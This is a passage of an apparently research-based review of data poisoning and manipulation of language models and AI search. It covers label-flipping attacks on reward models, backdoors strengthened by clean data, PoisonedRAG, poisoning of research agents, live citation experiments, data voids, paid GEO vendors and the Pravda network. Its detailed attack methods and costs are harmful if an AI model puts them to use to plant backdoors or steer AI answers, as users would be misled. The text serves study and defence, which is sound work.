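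The attacker must also be able to imitate the developer's fine-tuning. Sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B beat random ones on some other models, but for the destructive command, on only four of nine. Where a company sells fine-tuning as a service, an attacker can test examples on the model itself. With 200 trial runs on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, Muhamed and colleagues found two poisoned examples that worked 72% of the time when mixed with 200 clean ones.

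These datasets were very small, with at most 1,000 clean examples. Doubling the clean data sometimes eliminated the effect, although some runs still reached 71% under a more typical training method. The team did not test the chosen sets against active defences.

### Flipping preference labels

An annotator's only task may be to mark the better of two answers to a prompt. The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, which scores answers during later training. An annotator with only this task can poison the data only by giving the wrong label. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) calculate how few labels he must flip. They measure cost in flips and don't put a price on them.

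Their reward model describes each answer by a list of numerical features and adds them up with weights *r*. For comparison *i*, let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the difference between the two answers' features and *θ<sub>i</sub>* the share of annotators who prefer the first. Once training has found the best weights, they satisfy

$$\sum_i \theta_i x_i = \sum_i \sigma(r \cdot x_i)\, x_i$$

where *σ* turns a difference in score into a probability. The labels affect the weights only through the sum on the left, so any two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. An attacker who has a plan for flipping labels can look for a cheaper plan that gives the same sum.

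Suppose the reward model's only feature is how often an answer mentions Tarnwick. In four comparisons, the two answers differ by one mention, and in a fifth they differ by four. Honest annotators always prefer the answer with fewer mentions, so the reward model learns to penalise mentions. If the seller flips the first four labels, mentions no longer affect the reward. Flipping only the fifth has the same effect at a quarter of the cost.

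With thousands of features, the cheapest plan is harder to see, but Kusaka and colleagues give bounds on its cost. Write *d* for the changes in the original plan and *ζ* for those in a cheaper plan with the same effect. Let *P* be the projection that removes the part of a plan that doesn't affect the reward model. Then *Pζ* = *Pd*, and

$$\|Pd\|_2^2 = \langle Pd, \zeta\rangle \le \|Pd\|_\infty \,\|\zeta\|_1$$

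The last factor is the number of flips in the cheaper plan, so this number is at least

$$\frac{\|Pd\|_2^2}{\|Pd\|_\infty}$$

The attacker can use *Pd* itself as the plan if it keeps every *θ<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound of ‖*Pd*‖<sub>1</sub> flips. If it doesn't, he can mix in enough of the original plan to bring every *θ<sub>i</sub>* within range. In the stove example, *Pd* changes the first four labels by 0.2 each and the fifth by 0.8. The lower bound is 0.8/0.8 = 1 flip and the upper bound is 1.6, compared with four in the original plan.

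The reduction in flips should be largest when a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, because more sets of flips then have the same effect. Kusaka and colleagues tested this on an attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer. Their method cut the number of flips by 20% to 30% in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, by 8% to 13% in a dataset of 73,907, and not at all in a dataset of 3,820. The attack with fewer flips was sometimes weaker. In one model, it made answers 27% longer instead of 55%.

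Even after the largest reduction, the attacker must flip about 5,600 labels. One annotator in a team of 25 might handle that many, but the method assumes that the attacker can see the whole dataset and change any label in it. A corrupt manager at an annotation company is more likely to have that access than an ordinary annotator.

### Stealing from other contributors

Poison can also help an attacker copy a company's data. Furukawa and Oprea studied a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers from the public, then sells access to it. Their attacker contributes examples that make the model more likely to reveal other people's questions.

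Furukawa and Oprea added 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones and tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the best case for the attacker, 50 examples raised the share of questions that could be recovered almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%. Adding more poisoned examples generally helped the attacker, but in several cases 50 did about as well as 200. The gains varied widely among models and datasets. The smallest gain with 100 examples was from 1.19% to 1.28%. Most of the poisoned examples also got past the filters they tried.

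The type of access affected the results more than the number of examples did. When the attacker submitted 100 examples directly, he recovered 8.4% of the questions from the 14-billion-parameter model. He recovered only 3.5% when he could write just his side of a hosted conversation, which is the cheaper route but gives him less control over each example.

The attacker must also pay to extract the questions. The main experiments used about 400 topics and an average of 100 answers for each, or roughly 40,000 in total from the company's model. The stolen questions may not be worth much more than those he could extract without poison. Furukawa and Oprea used recovered questions to train copies of the company's model, and on one measure of similarity to the correct answers, a copy scored 31.0 with poison and 30.3 without. The test also favoured the attacker, because the researchers selected the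 most accurate recovered questions by comparing them with the originals.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Diluting poisoned data with clean examples made almost no difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that it can even make the problem worse.

Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model fine-tuned on the mixture answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Longer training on Michael's lists alone had no such effect, and even 20 times as many of them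 produced German in at most 4% of answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always appear together, so the model can associate German with either one. Training favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the German then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple regression model, where the strength of the backdoor is

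$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poison, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 for these constants, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With only 50 poisoned examples, the strength can't exceed about 3% however much clean data the developer adds.

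The experimental results match the formula on several points. The backdoor needed at least about 500 poisoned examples, and it failed when Clarke and colleagues removed the names or replaced the clean lists with general instructions. They saw a similar effect in a model trained on obsolete bird names. Adding modern names increased how often it answered Michael like a nineteenth-century writer from 8% to 72%. They used only small language models and did not test pretraining.

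Given this result, a developer that buys data from several suppliers might fine-tune a test model on each batch separately, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by combining the batches. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data already contained the necessary contrast, since every poisoned example came with a refusal of a prompt without the trigger. That may be why adding more clean data had so little effect in their runs.

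Dilution did work against a poison without a trigger. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used subtly biased answers to make models favour targets such as Catholicism. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000, so the attack depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A commenter on their post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggests, without testing it, that clean examples "push back" against a general bias but not against a rare trigger. This is the same argument made about nonsense triggers in pretraining, and Graf and colleagues' car brands still appear to be an exception.

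## Retrieval experiments in the laboratory and on live AI search

Poisoned text that a model retrieves does not have to persist through training. It competes only with the other documents that a service fetches for the same question, so a few pages can be enough even on a web with billions of pages. But the service must select the attacker's page again each time someone asks.

### From a published page to an answer

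Suppose the stove seller gives up on comment boxes and publishes his own article about the Tarnwick. Before the article can change an answer, a search engine must index it, which means storing a copy in searchable form. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when somebody then asks a question. The AI search service rewrites the question as one or more searches and retrieves pages from the index. A ranking program scores them for relevance and credibility, and the best ones go to the language model, which writes an answer with citations.

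The seller's chance of success *q* is therefore a product, like the inclusion probability for a training corpus:

$$q = P(\text{indexed}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{indexed}) \times P(\text{selected} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{selected})$$

AI search cites few of the pages it retrieves. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) analysed ChatGPT's searches for a set of deliberately difficult questions. In their data, ChatGPT cited 229 pages and retrieved another 9,358 without citing them.

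An answer can link to a page that didn't influence its text. Guerra and colleagues call a page "cited" if the answer contains both its content and a link to it, "used" if the content appears without a link, and "listed" if the link appears without the content. A seller whose article is only listed gains little, because the camper must follow the link to learn anything about the Tarnwick.

### Five documents in a closed collection

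The best-known laboratory experiment skips the first step. Zou, Geng and colleagues (*PoisonedRAG*, 2024) built question-answering systems on three collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents.) For each collection, they picked 100 factual questions, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five texts supporting each wrong answer. With the smallest collection and Google's PaLM 2 model, the system gave the wrong answer to 97% of the questions. Across all three collections and eight models, the rate was 88% to 99%, even though the attacker could not see the collection or test the retriever.

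The retriever in these systems turns every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same with the question *Q* and gives each text *T* the score

$$S(Q,T) = f_Q(Q) \cdot f_T(T)$$

where *f<sub>Q</sub>* and *f<sub>T</sub>* are the programs that produce the embeddings. The five texts with the highest scores go to the model.

To work, a poisoned text must score well enough in retrieval to reach the model and then lead it to the wrong answer. In the smallest collection, texts designed only to score well reached the model almost every time but changed 3% of answers. Texts written to support the wrong answer, with no special effort to score well, changed 69% of answers, even though only about half of them reached the model.

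The attack worked so well partly because the attacker supplied five texts and the model read only five. In the smallest collection, about 96% of the texts the model read were poison. Without the attack, the system answered 70% of the same questions correctly, so the collection contained plenty of correct information, but it rarely reached the model during the attack.

Zou and colleagues also assume that the attacker can add texts directly to the collection and that the texts stay there. An employee who can edit a company's internal documents may be able to do this. For outsiders, Zou and colleagues suggest editing Wikipedia and cite the 6.5% estimate by Carlini and colleagues. At that rate, an attacker would have to make about 77 well-timed edits to get five into a snapshot. Writing the texts costs almost nothing, since each took about two requests to GPT-4. But every question needs its own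 five texts, so changing the answers to 1,000 questions would take 5,000 texts.

### Research agents and competing evidence

*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned content still works when it competes with real web pages. The target was gpt-researcher, an open-source research agent that breaks a question into subtasks, searches for evidence on each one over several rounds, and writes a long report.

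For each of 25 questions, Pan and colleagues wrote five documents that supported a false narrative. In one setting, the attacker controlled the agent's document store, so no real documents competed with the poisoned ones. In the other, they added the poisoned documents to real pages from a web search and ranked them all together. The number of documents passed to the agent stayed the same, so each poisoned document that reached it replaced a real one.

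They then extracted 30 claims from each report and checked which ones matched the poison. Claims that frame a whole topic received a weight *w* of 8, plain facts received 4, and other kinds fell in between. The contamination score is

$$\text{PRISM} = \frac{\text{total weight of claims that match the poison}}{\text{total weight of all claims}}$$

The weights are a matter of judgement, but other weights gave the same pattern. Averaging the published results over the five kinds of question gives these scores:

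| Poisoned documents | Attacker's own store | Competing with web pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 24.6% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| 5 | 28.0% | 26.4% |

Competition from real web pages did not stop the attack, but the attacker needed four documents to do as much damage as two did in a store of his own. Pan and colleagues conclude that the share of retrieved documents that are poisoned matters more than the number of poisoned documents. In pretraining, the number seems to matter more than the share. Reading more pages should therefore make a research agent harder to poison with five documents, but training on more text may not make a model harder to poison.

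Part of the damage came from the agent's own planning. Early poisoned documents led it to choose subtasks that fitted the false narrative, and its searches for those subtasks then returned more poisoned documents. To separate the effect of the subtasks from that of the number of poisoned documents, Pan and colleagues saved the list of subtasks from a run with one poisoned document and reused it with five. The score stayed at 14.1%. When they reused the list from a five-document run with only one poisoned document, the score was 22.8%. In a test on ten questions, reminding the agent of the original question in every round lowered the score from 38.5% to 18.3%.

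Scores also varied with the type of question. With five documents competing against web pages, the score was 35.1% for forecasts and 14.2% for comparisons of methods. The lower score is more relevant to the stove seller, whose customers mostly want comparisons.

These scores would probably be lower on the live web. Pan and colleagues added the poison directly to the search results, so no search engine had to find it, and their ranking did not account for a site's reputation, its freshness or spam filters. They describe the result as an upper bound. Scores also varied by agent. On the ten questions where gpt-researcher scored 38.5%, two other open-source agents scored 7.5% and 15.9%.

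### Which sites AI search cites

Outsiders can't add documents directly to a commercial search index, but they can post on sites that the index already covers. To identify such sites, Liu and colleagues asked ten AI search services 120 questions in March 2026 about products, technical facts, news and opinions. The services were ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Grok and six Chinese services, including Doubao and DeepSeek. Their answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

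Each service relied heavily on a small number of domains. The top 20 supplied between 20.5% of citations (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin). On average, any two services shared only about six of their top 20 domains. Some services favoured their owners' sites. Baidu's domains received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on other services. A seller who wants to appear on every service must therefore publish in several places.

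Many of these domains let anyone publish. On average, ordinary users could post on 8.2 of a service's ten most cited domains. Liu and colleagues tested 22 such platforms by trying to open three accounts on each and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account:

- On 19 platforms, the barriers to opening an account were low or medium.
- On 18, posts appeared within minutes or with no visible review.
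- On 15, the barriers to both opening an account and posting were low or medium.

Some of the most valuable platforms were among the exceptions. Reddit was the most cited source on both Google AI and Grok, but it requires new users to build a record of activity, and its communities delete many posts. Toutiao, the main source for Doubao, lets people publish only if they have at least 1,000 followers and enough readers. AI search services benefit from these rules, which the platforms impose for their own reasons.

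### An invented concept, an old debate and a keyboard

Liu and colleagues then published their own articles on three topics: an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard, and the existing debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They posted one article per topic on each of nine platforms that the services often cite, for a total of 27 articles. The articles contained markers, which were made-up names and figures that could not have come from anywhere else.

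Over the next seven days, the researchers asked all ten services about the topics and collected 1,004 answers. Of these, 176 (17.5%) cited one of the articles and 75 (7.5%) repeated a marker. Eight of the ten services cited the invented concept at least once.

The paper also gives rates for each topic, but it counts answers from a service only from the day that service first cited an article on the topic. These rates leave out the services that never did so, which makes them much higher. Since every citation falls within the counted period, it is possible to estimate the rate among all answers by assuming that the three topics had equal numbers of answers:

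| Topic | Services that cited it | Cited, after first citation | Repeated a marker, after first citation | Cited, all answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 39% |
| Programmer debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9% |

On the same assumption, markers appeared in about 20% of all answers about the concept and about 1% of answers about each of the other topics.

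The weak result for the programmer debate is easy to explain, since people have already written a great deal about it. The keyboard result is harder to explain because the keyboard was as new to the web as the concept. But the researchers asked shoppers' questions about comparisons and whether to buy, and much of the material for those answers may have come from pages about existing keyboards. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

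The keyboard is the product in the study most similar to a Tarnwick. If campers ask 5,000 relevant questions a month and 1% of the answers repeat the seller's claim, he changes 50 answers. At ten cents each, they are worth $5 a month to him, which might not justify the time nine articles would take.

To check the main result, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television programme. They published three posts on each and collected 2,100 answers over a week. This time 32.4% of answers cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker. Citation rates for individual topics ranged from 0% to 58.1%. The only topic with no citations was a scented storage box, whose name the services apparently misread.

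The replication used ten invented topics and the three platforms that had worked best before, so its higher rates don't mean that the first experiment underestimated the danger. It is good evidence that a few posts can supply the answer on a topic nobody else has written about, but it provides no new evidence about topics that other people already write about.

### Where, how many and for how long

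An attacker who chooses the right platform may need far fewer posts. Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of similar articles about five obscure travel destinations. They published one article from each pair on a platform that AI search services often cite and the other on a platform the services rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited platform appeared in answers first every time. When the researchers added more posts on the weaker platforms, the most successful platform needed 20 posts before any service cited one. On the researchers' own WordPress site, 40 posts produced no citation within a week.

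So the seller would probably do better with one article on a popular platform than with dozens on his own website. The exact ratio isn't reliable, because the paired articles took opposite positions on each destination and the services may have indexed the platforms at different speeds.

Publishing more on the same platform helped less and less. The researchers invented six similar products and published between one and 20 articles about each on Sohu, a Chinese media site:

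| Articles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |

Twenty times as many articles brought 5.3 times as many citations. At an invented price of $5 per article, the cost of a citation rises from 21 cents with one article to 78 cents with 20. But each column is a different product, so some of the differences may not be due to the number of articles.

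The researchers tracked the original 27 articles for 15 days to see how long their influence lasted. Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while citations in ChatGPT and Wenxin built up over several days. The researchers deleted all the articles after the day 11 measurements, and citations fell. Those on the programmer debate had gone by day 12, but Doubao was still citing the articles about the invented concept on day 15, four days after the deletion, when the measurements ended. Liu and colleagues suspect that cached copies and slow index updates kept the deleted articles in the answers.

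### Data voids

Both the invented concept and the snack shop were data voids. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd first described the problem for ordinary search engines. In their account, manipulators exploit five kinds of void:

- **Breaking news:** people search for an event before reliable reports exist.
- **New terms:** somebody coins a phrase, fills the web with pages about it and encourages others to look it up.
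- **Outdated terms:** reliable writers have stopped using a phrase that some people still search for.
- **Fragmented concepts:** an unusual name for a familiar idea leads to different pages from the usual name.
- **Problematic queries:** a question assumes a conspiracy that no reliable source has bothered to discuss.

Guerra and colleagues argue that a data void is more dangerous in AI search than in ordinary search, because a fluent answer based on obscure blogs doesn't look suspicious the way a list of those blogs does.

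They tested all five kinds. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at an air show are always red, and published one web page about each. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 156 (31%) cited, used or listed the page, and 144 of those cited it.

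The type of site made the largest difference:

| Site | Topics | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain over six years old, with existing links (high visibility) | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New domain, submitted to Google by hand (medium) | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New domain, not submitted (low) | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the low-visibility pages, the overall rate was 42.3%. Pages that nobody submitted never appeared in an answer, presumably because the search engines had not found them. Visibility costs more because older domains are scarcer and more expensive. The whole study cost $1,080, or $19 per claim, but Guerra and colleagues don't separate the cost of publishing the pages from the cost of testing them.

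Success was highest for breaking-news voids and lowest for problematic queries. Features that GEO guides recommend, such as statistics and an early summary, made no detectable difference, but only ten pages lacked them, which may be too few to detect a small effect.

Users could do little to protect themselves. Neither a sceptical tone nor switching to another service reliably lowered the success rate. Sceptical questions did produce more warnings. Of the answers that cited or used a page, 41% also expressed doubt about it when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral and 26.8% overall. The success rate falls from 31% to 22% if only answers that repeated a page's content without a warning are counted as successes.

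All of these rates apply only if somebody asks about the claim. No one searches for a phrase that a manipulator has just invented unless he spreads it first, perhaps on a parenting forum. Guerra and colleagues left that step out of their experiment, and it could easily cost more than the page. Voids that already have an audience, such as the phone numbers of small firms, are more valuable because a fraudster doesn't have to advertise them.

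### From empty topics to contested ones

The live success rates are far lower than PoisonedRAG's 88% to 99%, although the live studies defined success more loosely. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the system gave the false answer, while Guerra and colleagues counted even a bare link as a success.

Most of the gap comes from the additional steps on the live web. If a page has a 75% chance of passing each of the four steps in the formula for *q*, it passes all four only 32% of the time. PoisonedRAG sets the first probability to one and almost guarantees the next two by filling every place in the retrieved results with poisoned text. The live averages also include services that never found the page, as well as the days before the page entered the index.

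The live rates approach the laboratory ones when a page has passed these obstacles and has no competing pages, because the service then has no other source on the subject to answer from. After Grok first cited the invented concept, it cited it in 94% of its answers.

When a camper asks which stove is best in the wind, the search service has many reviews, shops and forum threads to choose from. A seller's article must outrank them to reach the model, which then reads it alongside pages that contradict it. The experiment on an invented concept measured neither obstacle, so its 39% citation rate can't be applied to stoves. Popular subjects also tend to have the most competition, so the high rates usually apply to subjects that few people ask about.

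Contested topics are not safe. Three services cited the articles on the programmer debate within a week, even though Liu and colleagues used ordinary accounts and bought no fake engagement. A company with older accounts and more patience might do better. In Pan and colleagues' simulation, five poisoned documents contaminated about a quarter of a report despite competition from real pages.

Guerra and colleagues say nobody has yet fairly compared data voids with well-documented subjects. Success varied widely among their 56 voids for reasons they could not identify, so comparing a void with another topic would not separate the effect of competition from the effect of the topic. A proper test would keep the topic the same and vary only the amount of reliable content about it. It would also require planting false claims about subjects that people look up, such as vaccines, which is hard to justify.

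## Observed markets and campaigns

Almost all the spending that observers have traced goes on retrieval. These buyers use their own money, so they have more reason to look for the best return than researchers who plant an invented keyboard in AI search and don't have to profit from it. Their purchases are therefore evidence of which stage they think gives the best return.

### A $14 purchase

Liu and colleagues, who ran the publication experiments at Fudan University, also hired a GEO vendor. They posed as researchers who wanted attention for a new paper. They made up the paper's subject, an imaging technique called PedoSAT, and several figures about it. Before paying, they checked that ten AI search services and three ordinary search engines returned none of these details.

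The vendor offered a self-service package for $70 and a managed one for $140 a year. The researchers chose the cheapest option, at $14. Their payment went through at 18:16, and by 18:44 the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms. At 19:44, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the invented details in its answer.

Each post cost only $1.08, partly because the vendor already had the accounts and could spread the one-time cost of access over all its customers. Toutiao, which carried four of the posts, is closed to newcomers without a following, but the vendor used established accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses.

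One case, with one vendor, one topic and one confirmed citation, is too little evidence to estimate a success rate. PedoSAT was also a data void, so the posts had no competition. The stove seller could spend the same $14 on 13 posts and have none of them appear in an answer, because they would compete with thousands of existing reviews.

### The trade exposed on Chinese television

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV covered GEO in its annual consumer-rights programme. At CCTV's request, an industry insider used commercially available software to promote a nonexistent smartwatch called the Apollo-9 (China Media Project, 2026). The software wrote promotional articles and posted them online, and some AI services then listed the watch when users asked for recommendations.

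The Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报) reports in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) that an obscure liquor brand published articles on small websites claiming it had scored higher than Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands. Several AI services then put the brand in their lists of the ten best liquors. Much has been written about Chinese liquor, so the case suggests that attackers can succeed outside data voids, although it doesn't show how often.

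According to the same newspaper, a customer usually begins by asking whether AI can be made to mention his brand. The vendor and customer agree on which AI services and kinds of question to target, and the vendor collects the customer's publicity material and plans articles based on it. One vendor's employee said that the articles go to paid news sites, which influence the models more, and to personal accounts on large portals, which cost less and accept material that the news sites reject.

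Publishing articles for GEO has become a separate business. 央视财经 (2026), CCTV's finance channel, quoted a media company head surnamed Li as saying that websites charge a few dozen yuan (several dollars) per article and that some publish hundreds a day. He said these sites made hardly any profit before GEO.

Many buyers are small or new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns and have little written about them online. Makers of health products, physiotherapy devices and cosmetics are especially keen because their margins are high. Li thought that big companies would buy too. In his example, phone makers each spend more than 100 million yuan a year on advertising, and one of them decides to spend a few million on poisoning. But Li profits from the trade, and his example was hypothetical.

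### Eight answers out of ten

*生成式引擎优化（GEO）是什么* (宋 and 王, 2026), a National Business Daily investigation of nine GEO vendors, found that customers pay 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, usually for one month, for each "conversation intent", a kind of question a user might ask. One vendor said it proves delivery by writing ten prompts, putting them to the AI service, and counting the job as done if at least eight answers name the brand.

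This test is easier to pass than it sounds. If the brand appears in 60% of answers on average, and the answers are independent, it has a 17% chance of appearing in at least eight out of ten. A vendor that can repeat the test on five different days has a 60% chance of passing at least once. The vendor also writes the prompts, so it can choose wordings with little competition. The test doesn't measure how many real customers ask these questions, which determines the campaign's reach.

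Other sources give prices of the same order. Lv, in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, reports that one vendor quoted 3,600 yuan a quarter for a single keyword and promised results in seven working days. Liu and colleagues collected the advertised entry prices of 13 vendors between January 2025 and March 2026. At about 6.9 yuan to the dollar, the prices compare as follows:

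| What the customer buys | Advertised or reported price | Dollars per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of question | 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, usually monthly | $290 to $725 | 宋 and 王 |
| One keyword | 3,600 yuan a quarter | $174 | Lv |
| Cheapest package, Chinese vendors | $280 a year to $1,130 a month | $23 to $1,130 | Liu and colleagues |
| Cheapest package, English-market vendors | $29 to $2,500 a month | $29 to $2,500 | Liu and colleagues |

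The last two rows describe different products. In Liu and colleagues' list of services, six of the eight Chinese vendors advertise posting on several platforms, and none of the five English-market vendors does. (The paper's text counts only three vendors that advertise this.) The English-market companies sell software that monitors AI answers and helps customers write their own content, so their subscription fees aren't the price of a placement.

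An affected answer is worth ten cents to the stove seller, so he needs 2,900 to 7,250 of them a month to cover a price of $290 to $725. If campers ask 5,000 relevant questions a month and the vendor adds Tarnwick to 80% of the answers, the seller gains $400, which covers the lower price but not the higher one. A company that makes $100 per sale instead of $20 would need only a fifth as many answers, which may be why health products are so common among the buyers.

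The National Business Daily's reporters write that the effect drops to zero when the customer stops paying. One vendor told them that a competitor might push out a consumer goods brand within a couple of days. The vendor also said that its results for a cat food were falling fast, so it had to keep adding articles. The reporters call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which rival brands spend money just to stay where they were. Hu's model predicts this outcome when two sellers both attack.

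One vendor explained the constant expense by telling CCTV that AI services change their algorithms every week, so it has to keep feeding them new articles, according to the broadcast's text on the news site 环球网. A vendor paid by the month has an interest in saying this. But Liu and colleagues also saw citations fall after they deleted their articles, so at least part of the effect depends on upkeep.

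### After the broadcast

The trade continued after the exposure. Three months later, the Beijing Youth Daily found that more people had heard of it and that vendors now described their services differently. Some that used to offer to influence a model's answers now sold "source management" or improvements in how accurately models understood a brand.

China's internet regulator has since begun a campaign against abuses of AI, with data poisoning among its main targets. Local market regulators have fined individual vendors. The best-documented case is Baifu, a Beijing company described in 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026). Inspectors who visited its office in May found six plaques, with titles such as "China's most influential GEO brand", that Baifu had ordered for itself for a total of 2,400 yuan.

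Baifu had also published articles saying that it held 49% of the market and that 99% of its customers renewed. It had adapted these figures from competitors' publicity, and it spread them through media agents to raise its own position in AI answers. The inspectors found that Baifu had provided GEO services to only 27 companies and had no evidence that it had won them the AI rankings it claimed. They fined it 50,000 yuan, about $7,250. Baifu apologised, but said that the problem concerned only its publicity and that no customer had suffered.

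In October, Shenzhen's regulator fined a small vendor that had invented rankings in bulk the same amount, 50,000 yuan, according to IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* (2026). Fines of this size probably don't deter anyone. Baifu's fine comes to about 1,850 yuan per customer, less than the lowest monthly price the National Business Daily's reporters found for one kind of question.

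Both vendors got into trouble for making things up. *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (陈 and 朱, 2026), written by competition-law scholars, explains why. Chinese law doesn't forbid a company to publish true information so that models will recommend it, even repeatedly. If a vendor invents a ranking, a regulator can punish the lie without proving that any AI service repeated it. Proving that the vendor disrupted an AI service is much harder, because answers vary from one attempt to the next and outsiders can't trace a text from a website into an answer. Proof would take repeated tests over time and records of what the vendor published and where.

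The law therefore does not cover a large part of the trade. Most of the vendors the National Business Daily's reporters contacted did what the industry calls "grey hat" work. They took material that might be true, had an AI rewrite it into dozens or even thousands of versions, and published these daily or hourly. The reporters' main expert on this practice works for a subsidiary of the newspaper that promotes a more respectable kind of GEO, so he has a reason to disapprove of grey hat work. But the volume of near-identical articles fits what CCTV heard from the publishing side.

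Estimates of the market's total size are less reliable. Lv quotes the research firm iiMedia, which put China's GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025. At 3,600 yuan per keyword per quarter, that would buy about 2.4 million keywords for the whole year, so the total probably includes a lot of ordinary marketing.

### Peptide sellers and phishing pages

The clearest English-language complaint about sellers comes from the moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs. In May 2026 they banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy, saying that companies selling these products were posting covertly so that chatbots would pick up the posts (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

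If the moderators are right, the sellers put up with Reddit's barriers to new users because AI search cites the site so often. The moderators inferred intent from the posts they saw, and they also gave a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written text as reasons for the ban. The ban also harms members with honest questions about peptides, who can no longer start a discussion there.

Fraudsters' links also appear in AI answers. In June 2026, the security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to find or log in to the websites of large banks and shops. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports that 1.7% of the 2,905 answers, or about 49, contained a malicious link. Of the 20,706 links returned, 0.28%, or about 58, were malicious, and Perplexity returned the most of these. Since a typical answer contained seven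 links, many users would have clicked on a safe one. But in one Copilot answer, the first link was a fake Wells Fargo login page.

A rate of 1.7% could still be profitable. People who ask how to log in to their bank are about to type a password, so each victim is worth far more to an attacker than someone shopping for a camping stove.

Netcraft attributes the links to criminals who practise GEO, but it measured only which links came up, not why. As with the fake shops that chatbots recommend, criminals may have built some of these pages for other victims, such as people who receive phishing emails. Netcraft's findings from the previous year are better evidence of intent. TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI tools could be putting users at risk* describes an estimated 17,000 phishing pages, apparently optimised for language models, that imitated technical documentation and support pages for cryptocurrency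 users. Even in that case, the evidence of intent is the style of the pages, and the number of people who lost money through an AI answer is unknown.

Netcraft's earlier research in 2025 found that 34% of the sites in chatbots' answers didn't belong to the company the user had asked about, but the models had made up many of those addresses, which were unclaimed or inactive. The malicious links of 2026 instead led to working sites that criminals controlled.

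### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the main example of a state campaign that may be aimed at language models. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. Its operators have never disclosed a budget, but copying keeps their costs down. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign online interference, reported in 2024 that the sites carry almost no original material and mostly republish content from Russian news agencies and pro-Russian social media accounts.

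If translating and hosting a copied article costs between a tenth of a cent and one cent (invented prices), a year's output costs between $3,600 and $36,000. At the $1.08 per post that the Fudan researchers paid, the same number of articles would cost $3.9 million. But a page on one's own site may be worth much less than a post on a popular platform, as Liu and colleagues' WordPress test suggested.

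The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, argued in early 2025 that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with its claims so that models would absorb them. It cited the network's enormous output and sites so awkward to use that they seem unlikely to be meant for human readers. This is evidence of the operators' aims, but it doesn't show that they succeeded.

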